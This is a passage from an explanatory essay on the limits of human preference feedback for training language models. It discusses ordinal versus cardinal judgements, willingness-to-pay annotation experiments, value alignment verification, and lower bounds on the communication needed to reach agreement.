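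Recording a tie would train the reward model to give the long and short answers similar scores. This requires a model that predicts ties as well as wins, because the standard formula does not include ties. Recording indecision also worked best in Flanigan and Si's simulations of a single person.

### Which improvement matters more?

Even perfectly precise comparisons may not be enough to choose the best language model. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that no algorithm that uses only comparisons of answers to the same prompt can pick the most preferred model for every set of models and every preference. The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, where each model gives the better answer to one. Two developers agree on which answer to each prompt is better but disagree on which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm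 picks the same model for both, and one developer gets the wrong model.

The problem is the same as with the stop sign and the postbox. In the paper's medical example, one model corrects a dangerous answer, which is worth 100, and the other makes two improvements worth 0.2 each, but the comparisons record only one win against two. Real training involves such trade-offs too. The researchers followed 100 validation prompts during a DPO run, and 27 ended with a higher loss than at the start, even though the overall loss fell.

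The theorem depends on the kind of comparison. If people could compare whole language models, or bundles of answers to different prompts, their choices would still be ordinal but would show which improvements matter more. The theorem also requires the algorithm to succeed in every possible case. If one available model is best on every prompt, there is no trade-off to make, and in other cases the loss from choosing wrongly may be small.

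The theorem also assumes that people answer without error. If their errors follow a known curve, how often they choose one option over another shows how much better they consider it. But *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* argues that people notice an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous health advice almost equally often, so the choice rates would be nearly the same despite very different stakes.

The formula for best-of-N data uses percentiles, not utilities, so the gap between two learned scores can be far out of proportion to how much the difference between the answers matters. Suppose the answer at the 45th percentile has a dangerous error, the one at the 50th is safe, and the one at the 100th is also safe but better written. With N = 2, the learned scores of the dangerous answer and the safe one at the 50th percentile differ by 0.11, while those of the two safe answers differ by 0.69.

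Developers can change these learned differences by changing which answers the language model produces. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set about harmful answers, Pukdee and colleagues found that sampling more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring answers reduced it. They explain that mediocre answers fill the gap between harmful and acceptable ones, which widens the margin. The size of the learned difference therefore depends on both how much people care and how developers collected the data.

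### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure importance directly, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* collected over 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements from five annotators. The annotators reported that each judgement took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. No money changed hands, and the method assumes that each extra unit of money is worth the same. It also divides each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which puts the annotators on a common scale but removes any real difference in how much they care overall.

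They then trained models to match the stated amounts instead of only the direction of preference, and compared the results with ordinary DPO. In one test, the two candidate models differed on only three prompts, so annotators could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO selected it in 83.3%, so ordinal answers were enough in most cases, despite the theorem.

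In another test, where a reward model supplied the true utilities, training on amounts produced a 50% larger gain in average utility than DPO. This shows what exact amounts could achieve, but real annotators cannot supply them.

The benefits were smaller with real judgements and a full training run. The model trained on amounts picked the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, and the DPO model 51.1%. Weighting each case by the stated amount raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did better on substance but worse on style, at 55.6% against 66.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, it won 5.9% of contests against DPO's 3.8%. These results suggest that amounts help focus training on important cases, but both models were weak, and the amounts are only as precise as the annotators' judgement.

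Claims about how many questions graded answers save also need care. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) calculate that learning the order of K solutions to each problem takes on the order of K² · log K comparisons but only K direct scores, or about 24 times fewer questions for K = 8. But eight solutions form only 28 pairs, and a person who always compares correctly can sort them with at most 16 comparisons. The K² · log K count can apply only if the pairs are drawn at random or the answers are noisy. The calculation also treats a score as no more work than a comparison. A language model gave the scores in their experiments, so the results do not show that people could score solutions that finely.

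### Checking values and reaching agreement

We can test the trained system instead of learning more about the human. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, call a robot *ε-value aligned* if, under the human's reward function, its behaviour from every starting situation is worth at most ε less than the best possible behaviour. They prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed number of questions is enough to check this, whereas the number needed to learn a reward function grows with the logarithm of the accuracy. If the human can design the test environments, watching the robot in two of them can verify its alignment across infinitely many others.

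Checking the weights can take fewer questions than finding them, because their exact values don't matter. Suppose flat-hunting software weighs rent against the walk to the station, and it finds the tenant's best flat as long as the weight on rent is between 0.6 and 0.7. Two questions, one with two flats that tie at a weight of 0.6 and one with two that tie at 0.7, show whether the software's weight is in that range. Finding the weight to within 0.01 would take six questions.

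The test must also catch a robot that values everything equally. Any behaviour is optimal for such a robot, so it might behave well during the test by chance. Brown and colleagues therefore require every behaviour that is optimal for the robot to be optimal for the human too.

For human feedback, this saves less than it seems to, because the robot answers the test questions but somebody has to know the right answers. If the human can only make comparisons, Brown and colleagues suggest first learning the human's reward function from them, so the human must still answer elicitation questions and the limits of coarse judgement still apply. Their proofs for exact alignment also assume that the robot maximises a weighted sum of features it shares with the human, which a language model trained on a reward model might not do.

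Nayebi (2025) studies a more demanding task, in which N agents, including humans, must reach agreement to within ε on M objectives. (Here N no longer counts sampled answers.) He proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits of communication. With two agents, ten objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 270 bits, leaving out constants. With 100 agents it is about 660,000. Greater accuracy is cheap by comparison: halving ε adds only 40 bits in the two-agent case. In the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi stresses that once there are enough agents or objectives, neither computing power nor rationality can avoid this cost.

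Nayebi also shows that agents can send only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers without changing his upper bound on the cost. This resembles the reported-tie model, in which coarse answers with sharp, reliable boundaries are almost as useful as precise ones. Nayebi's result does not cover people who answer arbitrarily when a difference is small.

The lower bound doesn't prove that RLHF needs this many comparisons. RLHF combines annotators' answers without requiring them to agree, and a developer may need a system that does well on a few objectives rather than all of them. The bound also counts bits from any source, and a language model has already learned a lot about human preferences from ordinary text before anyone compares its answers.
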